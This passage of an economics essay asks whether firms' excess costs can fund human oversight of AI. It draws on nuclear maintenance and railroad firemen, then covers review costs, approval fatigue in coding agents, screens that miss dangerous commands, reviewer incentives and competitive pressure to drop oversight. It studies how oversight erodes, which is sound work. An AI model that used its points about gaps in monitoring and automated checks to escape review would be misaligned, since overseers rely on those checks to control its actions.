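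Hausman (2013) estimated in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, an earlier version of the research, that the change of ownership reduced fires by 46%, penalties and formal notices from the regulator by 35%, and unplanned shutdowns and power changes by 17%. These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman could rule out even moderate increases. Other researchers found that the plants' generation also rose by 10 percentage points, mostly because they spent less time shut down for refuelling.

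A reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel plants. If the fossil-fuel plants' running cost sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 for every day it stands idle. Maintenance that prevents a shutdown can easily be worth that much, and much of the same maintenance also prevents accidents. A regulated utility had less to lose from a shutdown, because it could often pass the cost of replacement power to its customers.

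Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, cast doubt on the improvement itself. They re-examined the unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Their results give little reason to think that competition made these plants much safer, but they don't show that it made them more dangerous.

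Hausman also limits the finding to plants with a strict regulator that can shut them down, because poor safety then leads to lost output, which the owner notices. An owner has less reason to prevent a catastrophe than an ordinary breakdown, because US law limits how much the industry has to pay and leaves the rest to the federal government. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the data can't show whether that risk fell along with the fires. The owner of a plant about to close has few future profits to protect and might skip some repairs.

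### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and kept the boiler supplied with water. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but US railroads employed firemen on them for decades.

The practice began in 1937, when the railroads agreed with the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, the firemen's union, to carry a fireman on all but the lightest diesels. This cost little at first because there were few diesels. By the end of the 1950s, diesels had replaced almost all the steam locomotives, so the agreement covered most of the trains in the country.

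The union said that the fireman could watch signals and crossings on the far side of the cab, look after the engines, and stop the train if the engineer collapsed. In 1950 it went on strike for a second fireman on large diesels. Most engineers learned their trade by working as firemen. Some states had laws requiring full crews, and the US Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's in 1968.

Railroad managements claimed in the early 1960s that unnecessary firemen cost them around $200 million a year, or roughly 2% of their revenue. They were campaigning against the job, so the estimate was hardly neutral. It also includes the firemen's full wages as waste, with nothing subtracted for any accidents they prevented.

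Like the iron mines with their repair rules, railroads could bear this cost partly because their direct competitors had signed the same agreement. Truckers, who were not bound by it, took much of the railroads' freight after the war. But that competition drew business from the whole industry, and no single railroad could escape its share of the cost without fighting the union.

The railroads gave notice in 1959 that they wanted to drop firemen from freight trains and rail yards. A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that most of these jobs were unnecessary, but the union still refused to accept the cuts. With a national strike approaching in August 1963, Congress ordered arbitration, the first time it had done so in a peacetime labour dispute. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, mostly as the men in them left, and protected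 many long-serving men.

That decision expired in 1966, and the dispute resumed. In 1972 the railroads and the union agreed to phase out the remaining jobs as the men who held them retired or were promoted, and to keep the position mainly for training engineers. This was 35 years after the original promise. No railroad had to go bankrupt for the practice to end, and the men left largely on terms their union had fought for.

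### Four differences between the cases

| Practice | Size of the cost | Who defends it | Do rivals bear it too? | Is the benefit visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for men in protected banks | About 9% of men's wages | Managers and the men they favour | Probably, while regulation limits entry | To the men, but not to the owners |
| Start-ups that avoid hiring women | Depends on the wage gap | The founder | Most don't | Only to the founder |
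| Refusing to employ children | The saving on wages | The owner | Not where others hire children | Rarely to customers |
| Safety at airlines and workplaces | Seldom recorded; 7% of income at one drilling company | Safety staff, employees and regulators | Up to the legal minimum | Poorly, because serious accidents are rare |
| Maintenance at nuclear plants | Partly or wholly repaid by extra output | The owner and the regulator | Yes, under the same regulator | Yes, in days without a shutdown |
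| Firemen on diesel locomotives | About 2% of revenue, by the railroads' estimate | The union and some state laws | Yes among railroads, no among truckers | Disputed |

A practice's cost is a poor predictor of how long it lasts. Firemen cost the railroads perhaps 2% of revenue, and removing them took more than a decade of conflict and an act of Congress. A company short of cash can cut its safety training within a year, and may not know how much it was spending on it. The size of the cost matters more when a firm bears it alone, as the Austrian start-ups did.

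Whether a costly practice survives depends more on its defenders' power than on how strongly they feel about it. The firemen's union could defend surplus crew by stopping the trains. The founder of a start-up can keep discriminating for as long as he accepts a lower income and the money lasts. Safety staff can warn a manager about a worn valve, but the manager decides whether to replace it, so safety practices depend on the manager's willingness to fund them unless a regulator or a union supports the staff.

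Favouritism in banks and the firemen's jobs on the railroads were protected for decades because competing firms all bore the same costs. How long that protection lasted depended on who could enter the market. Banks lost it when states admitted new competitors. It lasted longer on the railroads because their new competition came from trucks, which didn't give any one railroad a cheaper way to run a train.

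Making the benefits of a practice easier to see can help or harm it. Maintenance at a reactor is helped because the owner can count the days of output it saves. The firemen's union claimed a safety benefit, but after a commission examined the work and found little need for it, the railroads had a much stronger case for removing the firemen. Accident prevention at an ordinary workplace is in a weaker position than either because its benefit, though real, is not visible in most years.

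These cases can't fully separate the four influences, because some of them occur together. The firemen's union was strong enough to bargain with all the railroads at once, so every railroad bore the cost. A union with the same support at only one railroad would have been defending jobs that competing railroads didn't have to pay for.

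## What human oversight of AI costs a firm

Railroad managers estimated the cost of surplus firemen by adding up their wages. Having people review an AI system's decisions costs a firm more than the reviewers' wages. Work waits for their review, they sometimes overrule good decisions, and their attention drifts unless they have a reason to stay careful. Reviewers also save money by catching errors, so the firm needs slack only to cover the amount by which their total cost exceeds those savings.

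### One month of reviewed decisions

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide 10,000 small claims a month, and a person checks each decision before it takes effect. Each check takes three minutes, so the insurer pays for 500 hours at 40 an hour. The wait leads some customers to call, which costs an average of 0.50 per claim. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong decisions, but they also overrule 1% of the right ones, and each of these mistakes costs 20 to correct. Bonuses to keep the reviewers careful come to 3,000. A wrong decision that gets through costs the insurer 100 in mistaken payments and, on average, another 100 in legal liability.

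| Per month | AI wrong on 2% of claims | AI wrong on 0.5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' wages | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Delay | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Good decisions overruled | 1,960 | 1,990 |
| Bonuses for staying careful | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **Total cost** | 29,960 | 29,990 |
| Mistaken payments avoided | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Liability avoided | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| **Net result** | Gain of 2,040 | Cost of 21,990 |

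The reviewers pay for themselves with the less accurate AI. With the more accurate one, they cost the same but catch only a quarter as many errors, so the insurer has to cover a net cost of 2.20 per claim from other funds. The reviewers break even when the AI's error rate is about 1.9%.

The liability figure depends on how the law divides liability. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how to share it between the manufacturer of an AI system and the person who uses its predictions when the result harms a third party. If the manufacturer had to pay half of the insurer's legal costs, reviewers working with the less accurate AI would save the insurer 8,000 less, turning the gain of 2,040 into a cost of 5,960, although the errors would harm customers just as much.

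*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) lists four benefits of keeping people involved that the usual calculations leave out: knowledge that exists only in experienced people's heads, the ability to keep working when the AI fails, protection against future regulation, and public trust. The researchers, who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, combine these into risk scores using weights based on their colleagues' judgement, so the scores don't give the benefits a value in money.

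The regulatory benefit of keeping human oversight is the easiest to price. In one example, a British loan-approval role, restoring oversight after removing it would cost €200,000. If dropping it saves €60,000 a year and there is an even chance that a law will require it again after two years, the firm saves €120,000 in that time but faces an expected cost of €100,000, leaving an expected gain of €20,000.

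### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of human review. A developer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", and a colleague usually reviews it before it is added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year.

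They reached the target, but only in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The table applies the reported shares to a starting base of 100 pull requests.

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
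| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review by AI | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the share of pull requests they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company let the volume of pull requests outgrow its reviewers and sent the rest to automated tools, without deciding to abolish human review.

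The review that remained caused longer delays. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 at the peak, and 73 in 2026. Across all completed pull requests, the cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more of the work skipped this review.

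Less human review didn't lead to more visible mistakes. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before and did no more bug fixing than usual after an AI-written change. The automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes people used to catch, or human reviewers' comments may never have prevented many. He and colleagues also warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. A manager looking at the company's figures would still have seen a saving and no harm.

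This is one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so its increase in output is probably near the upper end of what firms achieve. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that human review is declining, but it is less clear how much AI is responsible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among people who ran fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

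In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Researchers disagree on whether AI-written code takes more work to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He and colleagues found longer waits but no extra rounds.

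Using AI to help with reviewing does not seem to solve the problem either. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results did not support the idea that this removes the trouble AI causes by increasing the volume of code to review, though developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to use AI.

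### How often people let an AI act without approval

Code review happens after the AI finishes a piece of work. A coding agent, an AI system that does programming tasks by itself, can also stop and ask permission before it runs a command. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, did this by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

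Approval prompts in Claude Code produced little review, according to figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off. Experience seems to make people more permissive. An earlier Anthropic study, summarized in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

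A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The value of human oversight to a firm is what it adds to the cheapest alternative. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six that it had let through. If a firm already had the automated check, adding the testers would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

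Anthropic sells the product and had reason to want this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Real developers might be more careful, but the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect a large difference.

Prompts also slow people down. Among business customers who adopted the automatic mode, developers who used it completed about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't. If the mode caused the whole difference, prompts would reduce output by a fifth, probably a far greater loss than the seconds spent clicking. But busy developers may be the most likely to switch the prompts off, so the true effect could be much smaller.

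The automatic mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Firms previously kept the approval prompts by doing nothing, but a team that wants its people to approve each command now has to choose that setting.

### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers who rarely find a mistake have little to gain by looking for one. Suppose that checking an item carefully takes effort worth 1 to the reviewer, and the firm pays him R for each item that turns out to be correct and nothing for one that doesn't. If he checks carefully, he always receives R. If he approves whatever the AI produced, he still receives R except when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. Being careful earns him only an extra pR on average, so he will bother only if

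R ≥ 1/p

The reviewer must be paid at least 10 per item when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 100 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Most of this money rewards him for the AI's accuracy, but the firm can't withhold that part without also removing his reason to check.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. It may do so even when people and AI together would produce the best results.

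*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated pay rules can't avoid the problem entirely as long as pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, but for these rules the paper proves only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes 100 times as large and its logarithm only three times as large. A more complicated rule might therefore be much cheaper than the linear one, though the proof doesn't provide such a rule.

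The model also assumes that the firm can't fine reviewers and that reviewers care only about money and effort. A doctor who would be ashamed to miss a tumour doesn't need 1,000 per scan. Someone who approves thousands of routine refunds is probably closer to the reviewer in the model.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors on purpose and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of 20 for each one caught pays a reviewer who checks everything an average of 1 per item, which is enough to make the checking worth his while. The firm's average bonus per item stays at 1 however accurate the AI becomes. With planted errors, effective oversight therefore need not become "prohibitively expensive" as AI improves, contrary to a claim in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which cites Bastani and Cachon.

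The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the planted ones and miss the real ones. Firms can reuse the AI's past mistakes, but an accurate AI makes few. Real mistakes also stay rare however many errors a firm plants, so each one is expensive to find. If wages and bonuses together cost 3 per item and the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 items, finding each real mistake costs 3,000, even if reviewers catch every one.

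### When checking costs more than doing

In the insurer's case, the cost of review stayed the same while its benefits fell. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of review with the falling cost of the work itself. In their theory, the cost of automating a task drops quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, whereas the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether it worked. The range of tasks AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check.

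Chat, images and short pieces of code were among the first successful uses of AI, perhaps because a person can judge the result in seconds. Checking a month of work by an AI agent takes far longer.

Figures from He and colleagues suggest that the costs of AI and human review are already close in programming. In April 2026, the average developer spent $856 on Claude Code and produced about 44 pull requests, or roughly $19 per pull request. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, about 12 minutes of review per pull request costs as much as the AI did. The developer who directs the AI still costs the company much more than either.

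Catalini and colleagues argue that it becomes privately rational for firms to use AI without verifying its work. Suppose checking a task costs 40 and the AI has a 1% chance of an error that would cost the firm 500 and other people 10,000. A perfect check saves the firm 5 on average, so the firm skips it. But including other people's losses, the check would save 105 on average, well above its cost. Liability for the whole loss would change the firm's decision, at least if the firm could pay.

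They also expect verification to become harder to buy. Junior staff learn to recognize mistakes by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer people will become experts. A firm that doesn't train juniors can hire experienced reviewers from one that does, so no firm has much reason to pay for training on its own.

The theory doesn't estimate any of these costs, and the cost of checking may not be as fixed as it assumes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list several ways AI could make oversight easier. For instance, AI systems leave detailed records of their work, and firms can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable or impractical with human employees. Automated tools can also do some of the checking. But Catalini and colleagues argue that when AI checks AI, both may have the same blind spots, so the check can produce false confidence.

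Firms wouldn't necessarily check more if checking cost less. Chan and colleagues distinguish a firm's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because a firm that could review more may decide not to spend the money or time.

### The oversight burden

The cost of human oversight as a percentage of a firm's other costs is its oversight burden. It can rise steeply even if the firm never hires another reviewer. If f is the share of decisions that people review, r the cost of reviewing one decision, and c the firm's other costs per decision, then

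oversight burden = f × r / c

Suppose a firm has other costs of 95 per unit and spends 5 on human review of every decision. Its burden is 5/95, or 5.3%. If AI then cuts the other costs by 90%, to 9.5, and the firm still spends 5 on review, the burden rises to 5/9.5, or 53%.

| | Other costs | Oversight | Oversight burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, every decision reviewed | 95 | 5 | 5.3% |
| AI halves other costs | 47.5 | 5 | 10.5% |
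| AI cuts other costs by 90% | 9.5 | 5 | 53% |
| The same, with reviews at half the cost | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26% |
| The same, but people review only 2% of decisions | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| The same, but each of those reviews takes ten times as long | 9.5 | 1 | 10.5% |

The total cost of the firm with a burden of 53% has fallen from 100 before AI to 14.5, but a rival with the same AI and no reviewers has a cost of 9.5. Oversight now makes up 34% of the firm's cost, while all excess costs combined plausibly make up 5% to 15% of a typical manufacturer's cost in a competitive industry.

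The 90% fall in other costs is an assumption, and it is far larger than the fall at the company where output doubled. Doubling the pull requests from each developer would at most halve the labour cost of each one, which is closer to the second row. These figures also leave out any money that oversight saves. If reviewers prevent errors that would have cost the firm 4 per unit, slack has to cover only 1 of the 5 per unit that oversight costs.

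Reviewing fewer decisions saves the firm more than making each review cheaper. If the firm reviews only 2% of its decisions at the original cost of 5 each, it spends 0.1 per unit on review, and its burden is about 1%. Relative to its other costs, this is less than it spent on full review before AI.

### Reviewing only the dangerous actions

The usual objection to expensive safety measures is that a competitor without them can charge less. This objection is strongest when a firm pays for the measures on every action. One proposal is to concentrate the spending on the few actions that could do serious harm. If 0.1% of an AI system's actions are dangerous and the firm spends 100 times the normal amount on each of them, its total cost rises by only about 10%. The extra money could pay for several human experts or a slower, more trustworthy AI system.

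The saving depends on keeping the dangerous category small. If 1% of actions fall into it instead of 0.1%, the same treatment nearly doubles the firm's total cost.

People may also review better when they have fewer and more important decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure dangers averted, because some users probably just wanted something different done. Anthropic argues for automatic approval in most cases but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

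The proposal's weakness is that someone must identify the dangerous actions in advance. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and an automated screen sends 200 to human reviewers. If the screen is as good as Anthropic's check was in the experiment, it flags about nine of the ten. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of those would stop about seven. Tired reviewers who looked at all 10,000 actions and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones would stop one or two. Concentrated review therefore stops far more dangerous actions than inattentive review of everything, but nobody reviews the one the screen misses.

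Random checks are unlikely to find a dangerous action that the screen missed. If reviewers also look at a random 1% of the 9,800 actions that the screen passed, they have a 1% chance of seeing it. Planting dangerous actions as tests, much as Yin and colleagues propose for reviewers, would give a better estimate of how often the screen fails, but only for the kinds of danger that somebody has thought of.

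Automating a series of steps can also cause harm even when each step looks safe on its own. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe a loan process in which each of five steps passes its own risk test, so the bank automates them all. By then, no employee may know how to process a loan by hand. They suggest a warning when automated steps take up at least 80% of the time in a process, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in it. They chose the 80% threshold themselves, but a screen that checks only single actions would give no warning.

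A firm can rely less on prediction by limiting what the AI can do. If an AI system can prepare a bank transfer but not send it, it can't empty the account, however badly the screen performs, and a person needs to check only the transfers. Companies already do this with employees, few of whom can make large payments alone. Such limits work for harm that can only happen through a known step, such as a payment or a software release. They work less well for advice, where the harm may depend on what a customer does with an answer that looked routine.

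Managers can also weaken concentrated review by classifying fewer actions as dangerous. In the example with a 1% burden, reviewing 1% of decisions instead of 2% would save only 0.05 per unit, so the cost of review gives them little reason to do this. Delay may be a stronger reason if an AI system that could have worked through the night stops at nine in the evening to wait for approval.

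## Whether slack could pay for human oversight, and for how long

A firm whose reviewers cost more than they save must accept lower profit, cut other excess costs or raise prices. Iron mines and railroads paid for unneeded work in these ways for decades. Several writers on AI nevertheless expect competition to remove people from business decisions, and some think even a small extra cost would be too much.

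### The case that competition will remove people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. In business, they expect AI to make investment and supply decisions better and faster than managers do. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to AI. A firm that keeps strict human oversight would therefore be at a disadvantage and might go out of business.

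Much of this disadvantage wouldn't appear in the wage bill. Suppose an online shop's AI could adjust prices every hour, but a manager approves the changes once a day. The manager's time costs 100 a day, and the shop loses another 2,000 a day in profit because its prices are out of date, so slack would have to cover 2,100 a day. But a bank that takes a week to approve a mortgage loses little if an employee spends ten minutes checking the AI's recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the disadvantage for any industry, so we can't tell from their argument where slack would be enough.

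An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of making an AI system safe. One way to measure it is by the extra computing power a safer model needs to do a task as well as a less safe one. If a developer has to run the safer model twice on every task and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike thinks that even a 10% tax "might be prohibitive" in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another developer's model. He expects that companies in such a market can't afford significant taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them.

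The 10% figure is a judgement, and the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the competitors. Leike points out that the products also differed in other ways. He also reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without this training, so some alignment work makes a product more valuable.

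The same tax matters much less to a firm that uses AI than to one that sells it. If a law firm spends 2% of its budget on AI, a 10% tax raises its total costs by only 0.2%. The tax also matters less where nobody is competing, as in Leike's example of using AI for safety research on a new model. If the research would cost 1% as much as developing the model, even a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11% of the development cost.

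In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes how competition can prevent an employer from paying his workers more, even if he wants to, because his customers would leave for a cheaper rival. The rival may also want to pay more and be just as unable to. Alexander lists four things that restrain this competition: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken them. Human oversight has relied heavily on a physical limit, because until recently firms needed people to make the decisions anyway.

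How much these pressures matter depends on what firms compete over. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competition over performance, cost and date (how soon a system is available). Human review can hurt a firm on all three, since reviewers cost money, sometimes reject good work and delay the rest. But Kokotajlo thinks firms may gain little by giving up things people value, and if so, only extremely intense competition would eliminate those things. He also warns that small differences matter more over time, as they come to outweigh luck.

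The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more certain about the long run in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*. He expects human labour to be uncompetitive at almost everything once AI is advanced enough, unless there are "serious massive constraints on competition". But he distinguishes people's labour from their values. A guard hired to protect a parent's children serves the parent's values, even though the parent isn't doing the work. Likewise, an AI system might check other AI systems on people's behalf. That would serve some of the purposes of human oversight, but only if people can trust the AI doing the checking.

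Carlsmith also separates two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. In some races, everyone would prefer to slow down, so an agreement could help them all. In others, one side doesn't value what the other is trying to protect. If ten insurers would all like to keep their reviewers but each fears the other nine, an enforceable agreement would let them all do so. If one of the ten sees reviewers only as a cost, it has to be forced to comply.

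### Whether slack protects values or lets them drift

One AI researcher replied in 2023 that the claim that firms can't tolerate even small alignment taxes assumes an efficient market. He expected a few cautious technology companies to dominate AI and form a comfortable oligopoly. As evidence of slack, he noted that OpenAI had probably held GPT-4 back for months and that Google had many unreleased models. He also argued that customers often pay for limits on what a model does, because they make it reliable, and that governments can require safety spending, as they do for nuclear power.

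He was right that the claim depends on how efficient the market is, and the evidence on productivity supports him, since firms with much higher costs than their rivals survive in most industries. His forecast of a comfortable oligopoly is much less certain. A developer that holds back a finished model shows that it can wait a few months, but not that it can pay a higher cost on every sale for years.

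*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the pessimists assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that the outcome would change if people were only 95% selfish. If this means that owners would give up 5% of their profit for something they value, the owners of the example firm would give up 0.25 of the 5 it earns per unit. This would pay for reviewing the riskiest 2% of decisions, which costs 0.1 per unit at 5 per review, but not for reviewing them all.

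In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander (2020) uses "slack" to mean weak competition rather than surplus payments. He imagines a planet where, once in an eon, a solar flare kills every unshielded animal. A shield raises an animal's food needs by 1%. Between flares, the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones, so almost no animals have shields when the next flare comes. Oversight that prevents a rare disaster is similar, because firms pay for it in all the years when nothing happens.

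Unlike an animal with a shield, a firm can drop its protection. If firms without oversight grew 1% a year faster than firms with it, the firms with oversight would take about 70 years to fall from half of the market to a third. Selection this weak would hardly threaten oversight within a manager's career, but a manager who sees a competitor do without a review programme can cancel their own in a week.

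*Studies On Slack* argues that a second layer of rules can protect slack from competition. Universities give researchers tenure so they can work on projects that take many years, and those that do this well may attract more money and talent. No researcher could create this protection alone. A country could protect oversight in the same way, but competition between countries would favour the protection only if unprotected countries suffered the disasters themselves. If an AI accident harmed all countries, one that had paid for oversight would gain little advantage over the others.

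A speaker at a December 2025 workshop argued that slack lets behaviour drift, mostly toward things people don't value. In his view, kindness and honesty developed because groups that cooperate do better in competition. Competition rewards cooperation when the parties have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and can punish cheating. For instance, a supplier that depends on a few large customers may keep careful reviewers because it could lose an account over one bad delivery.

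Some replies to the talk accepted that slack doesn't reliably produce good results but said competition doesn't either, and the speaker largely agreed. Others objected that AI systems might cooperate with each other and exclude people, or that those who cooperate only because it is useful will stop as soon as it isn't. The last objection applies to oversight, because a firm that keeps reviewers only to catch expensive mistakes has no reason to keep them once the AI rarely makes any.

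Drift can also make oversight less effective even when a firm keeps it. The coding-agent users who approved 97% of prompts were still in the loop, but they stopped few dangerous commands. A firm with plenty of slack may keep paying reviewers for years without checking whether they catch anything.

### An argument in six premises

The case that slack could pay for oversight has a simple form. It applies only to oversight that costs a firm more than it brings in, and it needs all six of these premises:

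1. Firms carry large excess costs.
2. Oversight costs less than this excess.
3. Firms can redirect enough of the excess to oversight.
4. Firms under pressure don't cut oversight first.
5. No rival without oversight pushes the price too low.
6. All this stays true as AI gets cheaper.

The first premise is fairly well supported. Excess costs plausibly make up 5% to 15% of a typical manufacturer's costs in a competitive industry. Nobody has an equally good estimate for insurers, law firms or software companies, where AI may take over more of the work. Some firms in every industry also have much less excess than the typical one.

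The cost of oversight depends on how much a firm reviews. Checking only the riskiest decisions can cost about 1% of other costs, well inside the range. Checking everything might fit at first, but it can end up costing half as much as everything else combined once AI has made the rest of the work cheap. The comparison also has to include losses from delay, as in the online shop, and subtract the money reviewers save.

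### Finding the money inside the firm

Even when the excess is large enough to pay for reviewers, it is hard to redirect, because somebody already receives it or nobody knows how to recover it. Suppose the example firm's excess of 15 per unit consists of 6 in wages above what staff would accept, 4 in overpayments to suppliers, and 5 in poor methods. To cover the 3 that reviewers would cost, the firm could cut wages and risk a strike, bargain with suppliers who may refuse, or improve its methods, which took the Indian mills months of outside help.

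Pressure makes these savings possible, as happened in the iron mines, but it also strengthens other claims on the money. When a firm frees 3 per unit in a bad year, a new review programme has to compete with lenders who want repayment and owners who want to stop the losses. In a quiet year there is less competition for the money, but people also have less reason to give it up. A firm close to failing may have no excess it can recover in time, even if an outside expert could find plenty.

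The best opportunity to pay for human oversight may come when a firm first adopts AI. Suppose AI cuts the example firm's actual cost from 95 to 75 while the price is still 100. The firm then has another 20 per unit that nobody has claimed yet. It can keep some of the people who used to do the work and have them check the AI, so no one has to take a pay cut to fund the reviewers. Cyert and March's theory suggests that managers agree to requests most easily at such times.

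This surplus lasts only until other firms adopt the same AI and the price falls. By then, the reviewers' salaries are an established cost, which protects them a little, but they are also one of the largest remaining costs that management can cut.

### Who would defend the reviewers

Whether a firm keeps oversight through the first round of cuts depends on who would lose from cutting it. The reviewers would lose their jobs, but in many firms they are junior staff or outside contractors, and few office workers have a union as strong as the firemen's. Developers and sales staff often want faster approval, so they may welcome the cut. Safety staff can warn against it but rarely control the budget.

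Lawyers and compliance officers have more influence, but they use it mainly to defend what a law, a contract or an insurer requires. Doctors, auditors and engineers who must sign off on work under a professional licence are in a stronger position. A hospital manager can tell a radiologist to work faster, but the hospital still needs her if the law requires a radiologist's signature.

A firm can also lose its oversight without anybody deciding to cut it. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of work reviewed by humans fell because the work grew faster than the number of reviewers, so defenders of review had no single decision to oppose. The fourth premise is therefore weak for ordinary firms. A firm could strengthen it by writing a minimum level of review into customer contracts, or by having outside reviewers report to the board instead of to the manager whose work they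 delay.

### When some rivals do without reviewers

When competing firms have similar excess costs, none can afford to cut prices much, which can allow them all to keep their human reviewers. A newcomer can end this, since it might start with AI doing nearly all the work and have no staff to dismiss or customs to respect. In the past, limits on managers' time kept well-run firms, like the better Indian mills, from taking over the market. A firm that runs mainly on software can grow without hiring many managers, so less efficient firms may be less protected in AI-based services than they were in textiles.

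Existing firms can start the process too. Suppose ten firms with reviewers compete as in the Cournot model. At the going price, one firm could afford to spend 1 per unit on review, the next 2, and so on up to 10. If review costs 3, the two firms that can afford only 1 or 2 drop it. If the demand curve is a straight line, each firm that saves 3 lowers the price by 3/11, or about 0.27. After two firms have dropped review, the third can afford only about 2.45, so it drops review too. That lowers the price again, but the fourth can still afford about 3.18, so the process stops there.

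| Cost of review per unit | Firms that could afford it if the price stayed the same | Firms that keep it after the price adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

When the cost of review doubles from 3 to 6, every firm in the industry drops it, although half of them could have afforded it at 3. The numbers are invented and the model ignores fixed costs, but the example shows why average slack is a poor guide to how much oversight an industry can sustain, because the firms with the least slack drop oversight first and make it harder for the others to keep it.

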